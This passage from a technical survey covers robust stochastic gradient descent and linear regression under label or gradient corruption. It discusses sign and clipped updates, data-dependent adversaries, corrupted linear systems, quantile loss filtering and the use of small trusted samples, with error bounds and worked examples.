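In linear regression, an adversary may be able to change only the labels. Let y = u · x\* + n + b, where u is the input, n is ordinary noise with standard deviation τ, and b is a label error that is nonzero with probability ε. The corruption is called oblivious, or blind, if b, however large, is independent of u and n. A corrupt gradient points along u or −u, and the adversary can't choose b based on u, so it can't aim the gradient as the lower bounds require.

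Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, apply SGD to the absolute loss |u · x − y|:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η(t) sign(u · x(t) − y) u

They let the step size fall as 1/√t and average the iterates. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the noise contributes at most order

τ²d/((1 − ε)²T)

to the mean squared prediction error. The terms that depend on the starting point and step size also fall at least as fast as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. There is no floor for any ε below 1. With 90% of the labels corrupt, the method needs about 100 times as many examples as with clean data. The user doesn't have to know ε or τ.

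The method works because x\* remains a stationary point. At x\*, the sign in the update depends only on n + b, which is independent of u, so the average gradient is the average sign times the average input. The average input is zero, so a(x\*) = 0 in the fixed-point equation. The corrupt examples weaken the pull toward x\* but do not move the point where the iteration settles.

Small label errors weaken the guarantee less than large ones. Pesme and Flammarion's full bound replaces the corrupted share ε with an effective share, which counts an error of size τ as 0.39 of a corruption and an error much smaller than τ as almost zero.

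Clipping the residual u · x − y is a less drastic alternative to keeping only its sign. It gives the gradient of Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, set the threshold λ high enough that no clean residual exceeds it. For inputs with mean zero and length at most 1, and with ‖x\*‖ at most D, the excess loss on clean data is at most

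λD/((1 − ε)√T)

Because the inputs average to zero and Huber's loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss on the corrupt examples is also lowest at x\*. Minimizing the loss on all the data therefore leads to x\*. If the inputs vary in every direction, the squared distance to x\* falls faster, as 1/((1 − ε)²T) up to logarithmic factors.

The inputs must average to zero, or the user must be able to center them. Norman and colleagues give an example in which the input is always 1 and the true coefficient is either 1 or −1. An adversary who reverses half the labels produces the same data in both cases. When the inputs vary in every direction, subtracting their estimated mean removes the problem. In simulations with label errors of 100,000 in 1% or 70% of the examples, the centered method outperformed both the uncentered version and ordinary SGD.

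Some error can remain even when the corruption is independent of the query point and the ordinary noise. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues, 2024) considers an oracle that adds such a corruption to the gradient, as a random vector that is zero with probability 1 − ε and otherwise arbitrary. For example, the oracle might return x + v with probability ε and x otherwise. The minimizer is 0 if v is corruption and −εv if v is genuine noise. The oracle's output is the same in both cases and σ is about v√ε, so any answer has an error of at least about σ√ε/2 in one of them. In regression, the random inputs make the same label error push the gradient in many directions, but here v always points the same way.

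### Label errors that depend on the data

An adversary who sees the inputs can choose which ones to attach errors to. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study a setting where chance decides which labels the adversary may replace, but the adversary sees the data before choosing the new labels. No algorithm can then guarantee a mean squared prediction error below order ε²τ². Methods that minimize a convex loss can do much worse when clean predictions can be large. If these predictions can be as large as V, then for every convex loss there is some problem on which minimizing it leaves an error of at least order ε³Vτ, which is above the general limit when V exceeds τ/ε.

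In one example of their construction, ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and V = 1,000. Almost all inputs are 1, one in 100,000 is −1,000, and the true coefficient is 0. When the input is 1, the adversary changes each label it controls to 1,001. Minimizing the absolute loss then gives a coefficient of about 0.13, so predictions are off by only about 0.13 for the common input but by about 126 for the rare one. The mean squared error is about 0.17, whereas ε²τ² is 0.01.

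All the corrupt labels come with the same input, so they push the coefficient in the same direction. The resulting error shows up as huge residuals at the rare inputs, but the absolute loss uses only the sign of a residual, so these get no extra weight. Huber's loss has the same weakness above its threshold. Raising the threshold would give more influence to the rare examples, but also to the corrupt ones. Chen and colleagues note that Huber's loss achieves the optimal order ε²τ² if the inputs are well spread, without such rare extremes.

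One method alternates between fitting the model and reweighting the examples. The weights must preserve almost all of the inputs' variation in every direction, so the method can't discard the rare inputs. With enough data, its mean squared error is of order ε²τ² ln(1/ε), whatever V is. The error still has a floor, because the adversary sees the data. If the adversary could also choose which labels to corrupt, it could corrupt every example of a rare input, and the floor would rise to order εV².

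### Honest gradients without noise

The lower bounds also need noise, because the adversary hides rare honest gradients or imitates them. Suppose instead that every honest answer is exactly ∇f(x). By the earlier fixed-point equation, the true gradient at the resting point of clipped SGD then has length at most

ελ/(1 − ε)

When ε is below one half, this floor is always below the clipping threshold λ, so clipping leaves the honest gradients at the floor unchanged. Lowering λ brings the floor as close to zero as desired. As an earlier section showed, this doesn't work with Gaussian noise, because a low threshold then weakens the honest gradients as much as the corrupt ones.

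A low threshold λ slows convergence. Where the true gradient is longer than λ, the uncorrupted gradients contribute (1 − ε)λ in the downhill direction and the adversary can subtract ελ, so the average step moves only η(1 − 2ε)λ along the negative gradient. For f(x) = ½x², η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a threshold of 1 gives a floor of 0.11, and the iterate needs about 113 steps to get from 10 to 1. A threshold of 0.01 lowers the floor to 0.0011, but the iterate needs about 12,500 steps to get from 10 to 0.01.

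Lowering the threshold gradually avoids most of this delay. If the threshold λ starts at 10 and falls by 5% per step, the average iterate settles at about a quarter of the current λ, even against the worst adversary. After 135 steps, λ is 0.01 and the average iterate is about 0.0025. The error keeps shrinking geometrically toward zero.

Assuming that every uncorrupted gradient equals ∇f(x) exactly makes the problem much easier, because an algorithm that could query the same point repeatedly would only need to take the most common answer. In a more realistic case, the uncorrupted examples in a data set have different gradients that all vanish at x\*. The noise level σ then shrinks as x approaches x\*, and so does the error of order σ√ε that corruption can cause. If ε is small enough that this error stays smaller than the norm of ∇f(x), the iteration can converge to x\* itself.

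### Corrupted linear systems

In a system of linear equations u · x = y with some wrong right-hand sides, every correct equation holds exactly at x\*, so its squared residual has zero gradient there. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems with Adversarial Corruptions* (Jeong, Needell and Rebrova, 2024) solves such systems one equation at a time, using the same sign update as Pesme and Flammarion but with geometrically shrinking steps. When u has length 1, the gradient of ½(u · x − y)² has length |u · x − y|, so the sign update is the same as clipping this gradient at a threshold below that length. Shrinking the steps has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

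Chance decides which equations the adversary may corrupt, but it sees each one before choosing the wrong value. For inputs that resemble random directions, Jeong and colleagues prove that for any ε below one half, the distance to x\* is with high probability of order

ln T · exp(−T/(d ln² T))

up to constants, including one in the exponent. Pesme and Flammarion's distance falls only as √(d/T), but their method also handles ordinary noise in the labels. If corruption is blind and equally likely to be positive or negative, Jeong and colleagues can tolerate any ε below 1.

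The constants in the theorem are very conservative. For d = 100 and no corruption, its schedule reduces the step size by only about 7% over a million steps. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 176 million steps. In one of the paper's experiments, the step size shrank by 0.003% per step, or by a factor of 1,000 in about 230,000 steps, and the error fell geometrically.

Other methods for linear systems skip equations with large residuals. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) extend this idea to general losses in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At each step, their algorithm draws several examples, computes their losses at the current point, keeps the examples whose losses are below a chosen quantile, and takes a gradient step on one of them at random. They prove geometric convergence to x\* if every clean loss is convex and its value and gradient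 are both zero at x\*.

The filter may keep some corrupt examples, but they have little effect near x\*. If the algorithm draws enough examples, at least one clean example has a loss above the cutoff, so every kept loss is at most as large as a clean one. Clean losses shrink toward zero as x(t) approaches x\*, so the kept losses do too. A smooth, nonnegative loss has a small gradient wherever its value is small, so any corrupt gradient that passes the filter also shrinks.

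To guarantee this at every step, the algorithm must draw more than twice as many examples as there are corrupt ones in the entire data set. In a data set of 100,000, that means at least 202 examples per step if 100 are corrupt, and more than 2,000 if 1% are corrupt. For smaller draws, Haddock and colleagues prove a weaker result that depends on the probability of picking a corrupt example.

An algorithm using the strictest quantile, which always picks the example with the smallest loss, often stalls because it keeps choosing examples that the model already fits. In experiments with regression and classification, intermediate quantiles often worked better than both this rule and ordinary SGD, and the best quantile was often near the share of clean data. The theory also requires the average loss over any sufficiently large group of clean examples to be strongly convex. A model with more parameters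 than examples violates this condition, and it may fit the corrupt examples as well as the clean ones.

### A small trusted sample

If the user knows that some examples are clean, the adversary can't remove the evidence they contain, but the trusted sample may be too small to contain any. In the lower-bound construction with ε = 0.01, only one clean gradient in 100 is informative. A sample of ten trusted gradients therefore has a 90% chance of containing no informative ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

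With m trusted gradients, the worst case is an informative gradient that occurs with probability 1/m and is therefore absent from the trusted sample about 37% of the time. When m exceeds 1/ε, this makes the unavoidable error along one direction of order s/√m instead of s√ε. This error goes to zero as the trusted sample grows, even if the untrusted data stay just as corrupt.

A trusted sample can also serve to check other gradients. Haddock and colleagues mention Zeno++, a method from 2020 that accepts a worker's update only if it is likely to lower the loss. A simple version of such a check compares directions. Let v be the average trusted gradient at the current point, and accept a gradient g only if it lies within 60 degrees of v, so that ⟨v, g⟩ ≥ ½‖v‖‖g‖. If v differs from ∇f(x) by at most e, every accepted gradient satisfies

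⟨∇f(x), g⟩ ≥ (½‖v‖ − e)‖g‖

The right side is positive whenever the true gradient is longer than 3e, so a small enough step against g lowers f. Clipping g keeps the adversary from making the step too long. With σ = 1 and 10,000 trusted gradients, e is typically about 0.01, so accepted steps are in a descent direction as long as the true gradient is longer than about 0.03. This limit does not depend on ε and holds even if 90% of the other gradients are corrupt, though the method makes progress only when it accepts a step.

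Honest gradients must also pass the check, but in many dimensions a single noisy gradient is almost perpendicular to ∇f(x). The check therefore suits averages over large batches that are either entirely honest or entirely corrupt. Near the limit of 0.03, an honest batch needs well over 1,000 examples to pass reliably. In the worst case, the check gives no better accuracy than gradient descent on the trusted sample alone, which stops where the true gradient has length about e. But the check makes it possible to use honest batches from elsewhere, which may be far more numerous than the trusted examples.

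Choosing between a few candidate solutions takes far fewer trusted examples. When most gradients are corrupt, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues returns a short list of solutions, at least one of which is good. It first lists several candidates for the gradient at the starting point. Because the corruption is blind, its distribution is the same at every point, so the algorithm can estimate how the gradient changes between two points by comparing the oracle's outputs there. It then follows one path for each candidate gradient.

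A sample of trusted gradients at the starting point can identify the right path. If the standard deviation of a single gradient is at most s along the line between two candidates, the average of 100 trusted gradients has a standard error of at most 0.1s along that line. When the candidates are a distance s apart, the midpoint is at least five standard errors from each, so the average almost always falls closer to the correct one. This works in any number of dimensions because the comparison uses only one direction.

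If the trusted sample is larger, its average can serve as the starting gradient, with an error of about σ/√m. The algorithm can estimate later changes in the gradient to within order aσ for any a > 0, so in principle it can make the total error as small as desired for any ε below 1. But the number of queries required by the guarantee grows as (C/(1 − ε))^(2/a), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.9 and a = 0.1, this number includes a factor of 10²⁰.
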